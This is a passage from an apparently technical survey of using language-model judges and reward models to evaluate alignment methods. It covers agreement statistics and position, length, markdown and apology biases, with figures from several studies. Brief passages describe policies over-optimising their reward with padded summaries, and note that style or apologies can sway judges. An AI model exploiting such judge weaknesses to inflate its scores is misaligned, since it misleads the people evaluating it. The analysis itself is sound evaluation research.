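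Policy-level agreement directly measures whether a judge ranks policies in the same order as humans do. Researchers rank several policies by human votes and again by the judge's verdicts, then compare the two orders. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed. This requires human votes on many policies, so most papers report only agreement on pairs of responses. Those pairs usually come from an existing dataset, and the responses may differ considerably from those of the policies under test.

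### Judge size and prompt wording

In 2023, Lee and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models as pairwise judges. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two results. On TL;DR summaries, the largest model agreed with the human label on 78.0% of pairs, the middle one on 73.8% and the smallest on 62.7%. With a chance level of 50%, the kappas are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.25, so the smallest model's advantage over guessing was less than half the largest model's.

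Lee and colleagues compare the judge's 78.0% with an estimate by Stiennon and colleagues that people agree with each other on 73–77% of pairs in the same dataset. The judge's pairs may have been easier, because Lee and colleagues kept only summary pairs on which the annotator had expressed high confidence. If the human figure includes close calls, as its description suggests, the two numbers are not comparable and don't show that the judge is as good as a person.

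A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Suppose 85% of people prefer the same response on every pair. Two randomly chosen people will agree with probability $0.85^2+0.15^2$, or 74.5%, which is within the range of human agreement. A judge that always picks the majority's choice will match a random annotator 85% of the time. A judge that matches 78% of the time can therefore exceed human agreement and still make many avoidable mistakes.

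The same study tried eleven prompts with the largest judge. These five show the pattern:

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Basic, with written reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Basic, with two worked examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed instruction | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with written reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

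Detailed instructions helped with summaries, where the judge has to weigh several criteria, and made little difference elsewhere. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness. On summaries, adding eight examples to the detailed instructions lowered agreement to 69.8%. Lee and colleagues ran ten more trials, each with one randomly chosen example, to check whether they had chosen poor examples. No trial did better than the prompt without examples. Sampling several chains of reasoning and averaging the results also reduced agreement.

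Most of these differences are small. Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so each figure is uncertain by about 1.5 points, although differences between prompts are somewhat more precise because every prompt used the same pairs. The highest of the eleven figures is also likely to be a little too high by chance. Using the largest judge instead of the smallest raised agreement on summaries by 15 points, while using the best prompt instead of the basic one raised it by 2.

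### Scores against pairwise judgments

He and colleagues measured human agreement for ten judge models on about 1,000 test pairs from each of the three tasks. Every judge worked in two ways, by scoring single responses and by choosing between two. The pairwise figures are averages over both orders. Five of the larger judges gave these results:

| Judge | TL;DR, scores | TL;DR, pairwise | Helpful, scores | Helpful, pairwise | Harmless, scores | Harmless, pairwise |
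|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 74.97% | 71.35% | 73.25% | 71.15% | 73.89% | 67.19% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 75.86% | 67.76% | 72.35% | 68.59% | 72.13% | 51.22% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.84% | 68.45% | 72.44% | 67.37% | 74.44% | 68.93% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 79.32% | 72.76% | 74.34% | 68.14% | 81.58% | 60.25% |
| GPT-4 | 76.12% | 72.91% | 73.81% | 73.67% | 79.08% | 55.64% |

Judge scores agreed with human preferences more often than trained reward models did in all 28 comparisons with results. With 1,000 pairs and 75% agreement, a 95% confidence interval is about ±2.7 points, so some of the gaps mean little. Three are below one point, including GPT-4's on helpfulness. Comparisons within each task use the same pairs, so the 28 results are not independent. Even so, sampling noise is unlikely to explain the consistent direction and several gaps above five points.

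Ties are a more serious concern. He and colleagues don't say how they handled ties or how many there were. Suppose a judge gives equal scores to both responses in 200 of 1,000 pairs and is right on 600 of the other 800. Its agreement is 75% if the researchers drop the ties, 70% if a tie counts as half a point, and 60% if a tie counts as a miss. A forced pairwise choice has no ties, so dropping tied pairs would favour the scores.

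If the published figures leave out ties, that might explain some of the modest gaps but probably not the largest ones. When a share $t$ of pairs are tied, giving each tie half a point changes agreement from $a$ to $(1-t)a+0.5t$. For Qwen2-72B on TL;DR, this falls to the pairwise 71.35% when $t$ is about 14%, which is quite plausible because Wang and colleagues found tie rates of 17% and 35% for two judges on RewardBench. For GPT-4 on harmlessness, $t$ would have to be 81% to erase the gap, which is much less plausible.

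The percentages are only weak evidence that ties were dropped. An agreement of 74.97% is impossible with exactly 1,000 pairs, because every result would then be a multiple of 0.1%, so the number of scored pairs must have been different. Dropped ties might explain this, but the pairwise results for a single order also aren't multiples of 0.1%. Unreadable outputs, or a test subset of slightly different size, would explain both sets of results.

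He and colleagues suggest that pairwise judgments are harder because the prompt contains two responses and is therefore longer. They don't test this by varying the length, and the explanation fits the harmlessness results poorly. GPT-4 loses 23 points on harmlessness and almost nothing on helpfulness, although the prompts for both contain a conversation and two responses.

The harmlessness prompt is a more likely cause, because it asks for the most harmful response but ends with "Preferred Response=". A judge that follows the ending and names the better response is marked wrong. If GPT-4 could otherwise identify the less harmful response 79.08% of the time, misreading the instruction on 40% of pairs would reduce its agreement to about 55.8%. This only estimates the effect confusion could have, and rerunning the judges with a consistent prompt would test whether confusion was the cause. Until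 someone does that, the harmlessness columns are poor evidence that scores are better than pairwise judgments in general.

Larger judges usually did better, but the gains varied widely. Going from Qwen2-7B to Qwen2-72B raised the scores' agreement with human preferences by 12 points on harmlessness but by only 1 on helpfulness. On helpfulness, all ten judges reached between 68% and 74% agreement. Noise in the labels may explain this narrow range, since Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide for themselves what counts as helpful. On TL;DR, Gemma-2-27B did no better than Gemma-2-9B, at 74.84% and 74.87% respectively.

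### Easy items, hard items and repeated runs

Judges have improved since then, but the improvement hardly shows on some tests. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models from nine providers as judges in March and April 2026. The models compared pairs of responses from MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench. JudgeBench has 350 harder pairs, in areas including mathematics and coding, with labels for which response is objectively correct. For models with built-in reasoning, the researchers switched it off or kept it to a minimum, so the results may understate what those models can do.

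| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | Agreement, JudgeBench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Test-retest, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 0.84 | 0.98 |

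On MT-Bench, each of the 21 judges agreed with the human choice on 79% to 85% of pairs. On JudgeBench, the range was 64% to 96%. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench by kappa and twentieth on JudgeBench. With 350 pairs, an agreement of 80% is uncertain by about 4 points, so differences between neighbouring ranks on JudgeBench could easily be due to chance, but the 30-point gap between Llama 3.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is far larger than this uncertainty.

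The narrow range of scores on MT-Bench is probably due to its labels, which record human preferences. When people disagree about which answer is better, even an excellent judge can't predict every vote, so beyond some point a better judge no longer scores higher. Questions with an objectively correct answer make it easier to tell good judges from weaker ones. Evaluating alignment methods involves both preferences and errors. For example, the right tone for a reply to a grieving user is a matter of preference, while an invented fact in a summary is an error. A judge validated only on preferences may be unreliable at catching errors.

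Norman and colleagues object to using raw agreement as the headline figure, which they say newer benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 still do. On MT-Bench, they find that agreement exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points and attribute the gap to chance, but chance seems to explain only part of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.70 with two equally common labels and 0.77 with three, but the reported kappa is 0.51. The agreement figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, and the kappa apparently includes them. If so, much of the gap arises because judges are poor at recognising when people see no difference. On RewardBench, which has no human ties, the same judge's agreement of 95.6% would give a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.90.

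The last column of the table shows how well each judge agreed with itself when Norman and colleagues repeated the same judgments three to five times. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and works for more than two sets of ratings. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.98, but Qwen was right on 64.5% of the pairs and Gemini on 96.4%. MiniMax M2.7 was less consistent than either but far more accurate than Qwen.

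Consistency doesn't imply correctness because repeating a judgment only reveals random variation. A program that always chose the first response would be perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance. Much of Qwen's problem came from the order of the responses, which the next section covers. A report of "99% consistent" verdicts rules out one source of noise but doesn't show whether people would agree with them.

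### Which measure predicts what

Data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, provide a real counterpart to the invented example with policies A and B. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 16,038 of these comparisons among 20 well-known models. They measured how often judge models and trained reward models matched the user's vote, excluding ties, and how well each reproduced the human ranking of the 20 models.

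| Judge or reward model | Type | Human agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard prompt | Judge | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard prompt | Judge | 67.3% | 0.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval prompt | Judge | 65.3% | 0.85 |
| Athene-RM-70B | Reward model | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | Reward model | 62.0% | 0.65 |
| Response length alone | Baseline | 59.8% | 0.34 |
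| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 56.6% | 0.95 |

The Skywork model agreed with users less often than a baseline that prefers the longer answer, yet it ranked the 20 models almost as well as GPT-4o did. Each model took part in roughly 1,600 comparisons, so errors that fell about equally on all models could largely cancel. Errors based on length don't cancel, because they always favour the models that write more. When users preferred the shorter answer, the length baseline was right on only 6% of pairs, compared with 54.5% for Skywork.

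The high correlations may not hold in papers that compare alignment methods. The 20 models came from many companies and differed widely in ability. Policies trained from the same model with DPO and PPO are likely to be much closer in ability, so a smaller systematic error could reverse their ranking.

Frick and colleagues also tested which measure predicts how useful a reward model is for training. They used nine reward models to choose training pairs from 128,000 responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained one policy on each set with DPO, and put the policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes. Five policies finished above the original model and four slightly below it. The best policy led the original model by 38 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55% of comparisons.

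Agreement on individual pairs was the best predictor of these results, with a correlation of up to 0.77. The ability to rank the 20 models was almost uncorrelated with the results. Skywork's reward model, for example, produced one of the policies that fell below the original. Scores on the first RewardBench were negatively correlated with the results, but the researchers had picked reward models that did well on it, so the range of scores was narrow.

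The contrast could arise because training and evaluation use scores differently. DPO learns from individual pairs of responses by one model, so every wrongly ordered pair is a bad training example. In an evaluation, errors on single responses matter less if they average out between policies. Frick and colleagues suggest a similar reason, that agreement is a finer-grained measure than a ranking of whole models.

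The evidence is still thin. With nine reward models, a 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and 0.77 was the highest correlation among many measures. The comparison pairs and the final votes came from the same website, which also favours a high correlation. The training experiment included no judge models, but Lee and colleagues provide one comparison of them. They trained one policy with labels from their largest judge and another with labels from their smallest. People preferred the first policy to the supervised baseline 71% of the time and the second 68% of the time. This difference was not statistically significant, although the judges' agreement with human preferences differed by 15 points.

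### Is a trained reward model worth having?

The most obvious advantage of a judge model is that it needs no preference data for training. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons for summaries alone, whereas a thousand are enough to measure a judge's agreement with human preferences to within about 3 points. Lee and colleagues estimate that labeling preferences with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as paying people to do it. The saving is smaller for common tasks, because researchers can download an existing reward model, as He and colleagues did for their MT-Bench experiment. Researchers also still need some human labels to check how good a judge is.

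Another argument for judge models is that a reward model can go out of date as the policy changes. Developers usually train a reward model on responses from an early policy, so it later has to score responses unlike any it has seen. A judge model avoids this problem because it isn't fitted to those early responses. Lee and colleagues tested the same small PaLM 2 judge both ways. When they used it directly as the reward, people preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 74% of the time, compared with 68% when they used its preferences to train a reward model first. In a direct comparison of the two policies, people preferred the one trained without the reward model 60% of the time.

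This is good evidence that the extra step did harm in that experiment. It doesn't show that staleness was the cause, because a reward model trained on a judge's preferences may copy them imperfectly from the start. The experiment also didn't use human labels, which are the main reason for training a reward model. A judge can also be less accurate on new kinds of response than on the pairs used to validate it, though this wouldn't be called staleness.

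A judge's criteria are also easier to change than a reward model's, because they are written in the prompt. If a developer decides that medical advice needs a warning, they can add this to the prompt the same day, while a reward model needs new comparisons and another round of training. But changing the prompt can also affect a judge in ways the developer didn't intend. Frick and colleagues had judges choose between correct and incorrect answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 59% of pairs with one published prompt and 68% with another. Two papers that name the same judge may use quite different measures, so each needs to include the full prompt.

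One advantage of reward models is that they take less computation, because a reward model reads the response once and outputs a number, while a judge may write a paragraph of reasoning first. This matters most during training. In the Frick experiment, each reward model scored 128,000 responses for one training run. Lee and colleagues chose their smallest judge for direct scoring to save computation, and it also had the lowest agreement on summaries. The savings matter much less in evaluation, where testing eight policies on 1,000 prompts takes 8,000 scores, which is feasible even with a large judge.

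A reward model's behaviour also stays fixed as long as its weights do. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update hosted models without notice, so a judge behind an API may give different scores six months later. But a judge with downloadable weights, such as Qwen2-72B-Instruct, is as stable as a reward model if researchers record the prompt and decoding settings.

The remaining argument for reward models is that they learn from the human choices that the evaluation is meant to predict. The gap between two rewards can therefore be read as a prediction of how often people will prefer one response, which a gap between judge scores cannot. This advantage is hard to see in the agreement figures. In the Chatbot Arena data, the best single judge reached 67.7% and the best reward model 66.6%. On the correctness pairs, Athene-RM-70B reached 69% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 68%. An 8-billion-parameter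 reward model did as well on those pairs as a 70-billion-parameter judge, so training on human labels may have reduced the model size needed more than it raised the best achievable score. These models date from 2024, and Norman and colleagues included no trained reward models in their newer comparison.

A strong judge with a published prompt is therefore more practical for scoring a handful of finished policies, provided someone has checked it on responses from those policies. A reward model is more attractive when training needs hundreds of thousands of scores and suitable human labels already exist. It can also serve as a second measure in an evaluation, as it takes little compute to run.

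### When judges agree with each other more than with a reward model

A second measure raises the question of what to make of disagreement. He and colleagues correlated four judges' scores not only with GPT-4's, as described earlier, but also with those of Llama-3.1-405B and a trained reward model. They used 2,000 responses per task and averaged the correlations over the three tasks:

| Judge | With GPT-4 | With Llama-3.1-405B | With the reward model |
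|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Three of the four judges agree clearly more with other judges than with the reward model. This could be because the judges are good and the reward model is mediocre. Or the judges may share mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar text, while the reward model makes different ones. A small calculation shows that we can't tell from the correlations which explanation is right.

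Suppose a judge's score is the sum of true quality, an error that all judges share, and an error of its own. The reward model's score is true quality plus an independent error. The numbers in the first four rows are variances, which measure how much each part varies between responses:

| | Judges share errors | Reward model is noisy |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Error shared by judges | 0.20 | 0 |
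| Each judge's own error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reward model's error | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Correlation between two judges | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between judge and reward model | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Correlation between judge and true quality | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Correlation between reward model and true quality | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Both columns reproduce the figures for Qwen2-72B-Instruct. The reward model is the better measure of quality in the first column, and the judge is better in the second.

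The gap may also have a technical cause. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so a reward model trained with it could add 3 to every response on one prompt and subtract 2 on another without changing any prediction. Judge scores follow one scale for all prompts, so these shifts would lower the correlation across prompts even if both measures ranked the responses to every prompt identically. Correlating the score differences within each pair would remove this effect. Researchers would have to test both the judges and the reward model against human labels on the same responses to find out which is closer to what people want.

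## Biases from the order, length and style of responses

Judges that agree with each other may share the same mistakes. Some of these mistakes are known to occur because the order, length or formatting of two responses affects the judge's verdict. An alignment method can change length and formatting without making the responses better, so these errors can determine which method scores higher.

A judge is biased if its verdict changes with a feature that shouldn't matter while the content stays the same. Let $y'$ be a version of response $y$ with the same content and a different feature, such as a bulleted list in place of a paragraph. The bias is

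$$b=\mathbb{E}\big[j(x,y')-j(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[h(x,y')-h(x,y)\big],$$

where $j$ and $h$ are again the verdicts of the judge and of people. If people don't care about the feature, the second term is zero. If they like lists a little and the judge likes them a lot, only the excess counts as bias.

Scores can correlate with a feature such as length even when the judge has no bias toward it. A judge that scored only coverage would tend to give long summaries higher scores, because long summaries tend to cover more. A bias can also exist without a correlation. If a policy pads its answers mainly when they contain little substance, a judge that rewards padding might give long and short answers the same average score. Separating bias from quality therefore requires pairs of responses that have the same content but differ in the feature being tested.

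### Position bias

In a pairwise judgment, the judge reads one response before the other, and some judges favour one position. Researchers measure this bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders and checking whether it picks the same response both times.

Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first on 19% of pairs, and prefers policy A's response to policy B's on 60% of the rest. If A always comes first, its win rate is 0.81 × 60% + 19% = 67.6%. If A always comes second, its win rate is 48.6% and B appears better. Averaging the two orders gives 58.1%.

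In that average, each policy gets the favoured slot equally often, so position can't benefit either one. But the verdicts on those 19% of pairs still contain no information about quality, and counting each pair as half a win for A pulls the win rate towards 50%. With 1,000 prompts, the average over both orders has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Showing each pair once, in a random order, gives the same expected win rate with a standard error of about 1.6 points, because each position-driven verdict becomes a coin flip. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a similar design for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, in which each pair is judged once and the order is swapped on every second prompt.

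Norman and colleagues measured position bias in 21 judges. They also report flip rates, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order does, for 17 of them:

| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
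| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict almost as often as Qwen 3 8B, but its position bias is about a tenth as large, so its changes must have gone almost equally towards the first and the second response. Such changes add noise to a win rate without favouring either policy, even if one policy's response is always shown first.

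The bias figures are more useful for ranking judges than for correcting a win rate. Norman and colleagues define the bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that go to one slot. A judge that flips on 18.9% of pairs, always towards the same slot, gives that slot about 59.5% of its verdicts, so its bias should be at most 0.095. The published figure for Qwen is twice that. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers combined the verdicts from the two orders, and this is also unclear for their results on length.

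The average flip rate was 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder pairs, and 10% on MT-Bench. Policies trained from the same starting model may also give similar responses that are hard to tell apart, so the MT-Bench figures could underestimate flip rates in comparisons between alignment methods.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports lower figures from a different test, in which five judges compared pairs of identical responses. Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges could declare a tie, which is the obvious answer for identical texts, so a judge can pass this test and still rely on position when two different responses are close in quality.

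A score given to a single response has no position bias because there is no second response, but the response's length and formatting can still affect the score.

### Two studies of length bias

Soumik also tested whether judges prefer longer responses, and found a strong preference in some of them. Norman and colleagues found almost none in any judge. All five of Soumik's judges appear in both studies:

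| Judge | Length bias, Soumik | Length correlation, Norman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

So the choice of judges can't explain the conflict. Silent updates to hosted models probably don't explain it for Llama 3.3 either, since anyone can download its weights. The studies differ in what they measured and in the pairs they used.

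Soumik's figure is the share of pairs where the judge prefers the longer response, minus the share where it prefers the shorter one. A value of +0.44 equals a 72% win rate for the longer response, with ties counted as half. For each of the test's 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and an expanded version that was supposed to add detail but no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded versions 178.

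This design holds content roughly fixed, but with 50 pairs, each figure is uncertain by up to about 0.28. The results for Claude and GPT-4o are therefore compatible with no bias, while those for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly positive. In 16 pairs the "expansion" was shorter than the original answer, so Soumik classified those pairs by their actual length. Soumik didn't ask people to compare the pairs, so part of the +0.44 may be a preference that people share, if readers find some of the extra explanation useful.

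For each of 21 judges, Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in response length and the judge's verdict across 2,391 ordinary MT-Bench pairs. The largest correlation was 0.010. With this many pairs, the standard error is about 0.02, so none of the correlations differs measurably from zero. More importantly, content varies along with length in these pairs, so a near-zero correlation could mean that there is no bias or that differences in quality offset it.

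Correlations so close to zero are surprising even for an unbiased judge. In the Chatbot Arena data of Frick and colleagues, always picking the longer response matched the human vote on 59.8% of pairs. If people's preferences on MT-Bench are similar, a judge that agrees with them on more than 80% of pairs should show a clear positive correlation even if it has no length bias.

The way the researchers combined the two orders might explain this. Suppose a judge always chooses the longer response, which comes first in the original order. The judge then picks the first slot before the swap and the second slot after it. If the analysis records which slot was picked but keeps the length difference from the original order, the two results cancel and the correlation is zero. This is only a guess, but the individual verdicts, which Norman and colleagues plan to release, would show whether it is right.

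Both studies can be right, because padding an answer can sway some judges even if length doesn't predict verdicts on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues advise against continuing to give length bias a prominent place in judge validation, but the correlations are weak support for this, since only Soumik's experiment tests for bias as defined above. They also caution that other prompts and measures might give different results. Researchers who compare alignment methods can run Soumik's test on their own judge, ideally with about 400 pairs, which reduces the uncertainty to about 0.1.

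### Adjusting a win rate for length

Length-controlled win rates try to estimate how often a policy would win if its responses were as long as the reference responses. As *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes the standard calculation for AlpacaEval, a logistic regression separates the effects of quality and length, and the length difference is then set to zero. A simplified version is

$$P(\text{policy wins on prompt } i)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta\,\Delta_i),$$

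where $\Delta_i$ is the length of the policy's response minus the length of the reference, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The length-controlled win rate is $\sigma(\alpha)$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, $\beta$ is 0.6 per hundred characters, and the policy's responses are typically about a hundred characters longer. The raw win rate is then about $\sigma(0.8)$, or 69%, and the length-controlled one is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%.

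*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that adjusting for length raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena to 0.98. Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter responses, moved up the ranking, while open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback lost the most places. This is good evidence that the judge had overvalued length compared with human voters. However, as with the ranking of 20 models by Frick and colleagues, a high correlation across 38 varied models is weak evidence that the benchmark can correctly rank models of similar quality.

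The adjustment doesn't remove every effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) presents a Llama-3-8B model trained to obey length limits. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. Some of that range may reflect real changes in quality, but a developer could still gain several percentage points by requesting the length that scores highest.

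The regression also needs the difference in length between response and reference to vary. If every response were exactly a hundred characters longer than the reference, the data would determine only the sum of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Then $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.6$ would fit as well as $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, but the length-controlled win rate would be 55% in the first case and 67% in the second. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this problem for a policy whose responses grew by 1,883 characters on average, and points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for it. One suggested remedy is to prompt the models for shorter or longer answers.

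Mean scores for single responses can be adjusted similarly. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) regresses the judge score on the method, the underlying model and the response length, then removes the length term. The regression assumes that an extra hundred characters changes the score by the same amount for every method. This assumption may fail if one method's longer responses add facts and another's add filler.

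A more basic objection is that a method may improve responses partly by making them longer. Suppose a new method trains a policy to include the question that a Reddit poster is asking, which makes its summaries longer and better. The coefficient $\beta$ then includes both the judge's bias and the value of the added content, so setting the length difference to zero removes both. The adjusted result is a valid comparison of summaries of equal length, but it understates how much people would prefer the new policy's actual summaries.

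Soumik's experiment includes 25 pairs in which length clearly matters, because one response is a complete answer and the other is the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The five judges preferred the complete answer on 88% to 100% of these pairs. A regression on these pairs would attribute the preference to length, although most readers would presumably also prefer the complete answer.

Researchers can separate the two effects with human labels. If they fit the same regression to human and judge verdicts on the same pairs, the difference between the two values of $\beta$ estimates how much the judge overvalues length. Without human labels, it is best to report both the raw and length-controlled win rates, so that readers can see whether the adjustment changes the ranking.

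### The 98% win rate on TL;DR

He and colleagues report response lengths alongside their main results, so their experiment shows how difficult these figures are to interpret. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, and lengths are in characters:

| Method | TL;DR wins | Length | Helpful wins | Length | Harmless wins | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, stored human preferences | 67.2% | 160 | 81.3% | 275 | 77.9% | 115 |
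| DPO, judge preferences | 78.5% | 207 | 89.8% | 654 | 83.6% | 45 |
| IPO, judge preferences | 76.3% | 206 | 79.7% | 649 | 84.9% | 43 |
| SLiC, judge preferences | 78.3% | 207 | 90.9% | 667 | 84.0% | 44 |
| RLOO, judge scores | 80.2% | 162 | 88.3% | 379 | 84.6% | 49 |
| PPO, judge scores | 65.9% | 146 | 72.9% | 185 | 82.2% | 29 |
| Best-of-n fine-tuning, judge scores | 98.1% | 409 | 88.3% | 502 | 84.4% | 51 |
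| DAR, judge scores | 98.3% | 250 | 92.7% | 362 | 85.8% | 51 |

On TL;DR, best-of-n fine-tuning produced summaries two and a half times as long as RLOO's, and its win rate was 18 percentage points higher. The two methods with win rates of 98% also produced the longest summaries. Across all eight methods, the correlation between length and win rate is 0.82 on TL;DR and 0.48 on helpfulness. It is −0.77 on harmlessness, mostly because of one method with long responses and a low win rate.

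Length can't fully explain the win rates. DAR won as often as best-of-n, though its summaries were 39% shorter. RLOO and DPO on stored preferences produced summaries of nearly equal length, but their win rates differed by 13 points. On helpfulness, DPO with judge preferences beat IPO by 10 points with responses of about the same length.

Soumik found that padded answers had a 72% win rate with Llama 3.3 as the judge, which corresponds to adding 0.94 inside $\sigma$ in the logistic model. The padded answers were 2.8 times as long as the originals, similar to the length ratio between best-of-n and RLOO. Adding 0.94 inside $\sigma$ for RLOO would raise its win rate from 80% to about 91%, so a bias as strong as Llama's could account for roughly 11 of the 18 points. Soumik didn't test GPT-4-Turbo's bias, which might be smaller or larger.

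These figures don't show whether the longer summaries were better. With up to 409 characters, a summary can include details that RLOO's had to omit, and coverage is one of the criteria for the task. But a judge that favours detail could also reward information that a reader would prefer to skip. He and colleagues interpret the long best-of-n summaries as a sign that the policy over-optimised its reward, and DAR's shorter ones as a sign that it avoided this. That is plausible, but the averages are also consistent with the longer summaries being better. Human comparisons of the summaries would help, as would a test with the same length limit for both methods.

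### Formatting, tone and correctness

Formatting affected four of Soumik's five judges more than length did; Llama 3.3 was the exception. Each pair contained the same answer in plain prose and in markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold text. Averaged over both orders, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. The preference was strong for factual questions and much weaker for creative writing.

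People may find markdown easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time. GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time, and the other four judges 73% to 97%. The study is small, and the two annotators agreed on only 53% of pairs, but the 40-point gap for the most biased judges is too large to be explained by chance in 60 human verdicts.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, examined which qualities drive a judge's overall verdict. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 prompts in which a judge compares each model's responses with those of an older GPT-4. The researchers asked for an overall preference and also for one on each of five criteria. They then correlated the models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores, averaging over four judges:

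| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations don't prove that style caused the overall verdicts. A judge may favor a response for its accuracy and also rate its style highly. Safety scores also hardly differed between most models, which makes any correlation with them hard to detect.

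Their second experiment is better evidence because it changed the responses. The team took the highest-scoring model's answers, altered them in one way at a time and measured how much the score from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, fell. Making the wording repetitive lowered the score by 8%, and changing one important fact lowered it by 13%. Compressing the answers as much as possible, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%. Rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

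A sarcastic tone affected the judge far more than a serious factual error did. The changes weren't equal in size, though, because the error appeared in one place while the sarcasm ran through the whole answer. Most users would also mind an assistant that insults them. The results show that this judge often missed an error in an otherwise polished answer, but they don't fairly measure how much weight it gives to tone relative to accuracy.

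In their comparison of training stages, adding DPO to one fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model raised its Arena-Hard score from 18.0 to 40.8. On tests with known answers, its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9 and its instruction-following score from 36.6 to 38.5, but its world-knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The judge's score alone would show a large improvement but not the loss of knowledge.

Some of the rise may still reflect what people want. Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, so the judge and human voters share many preferences. If the evaluation is meant to measure human preference, the judge's preference for a pleasant style is a bias only to the extent that it is stronger than people's. That preference is an error in an evaluation of factual accuracy, even when people share it.

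### Apologies and refusals in safety judgments

A refusal often begins with an apology, so a judge may treat an apology as a sign of safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested this by adding features such as apologies, extra length and appeals to authority to responses, and found that apologies misled most judges. In one test, where the correct verdict was a tie, a score near zero meant that the added feature had little or no effect on the verdict. Llama 3 70B scored 66 for apologies but only 8 for extra length. The smaller Llama 3 8B scored 48 for apologies and 1 for extra length.

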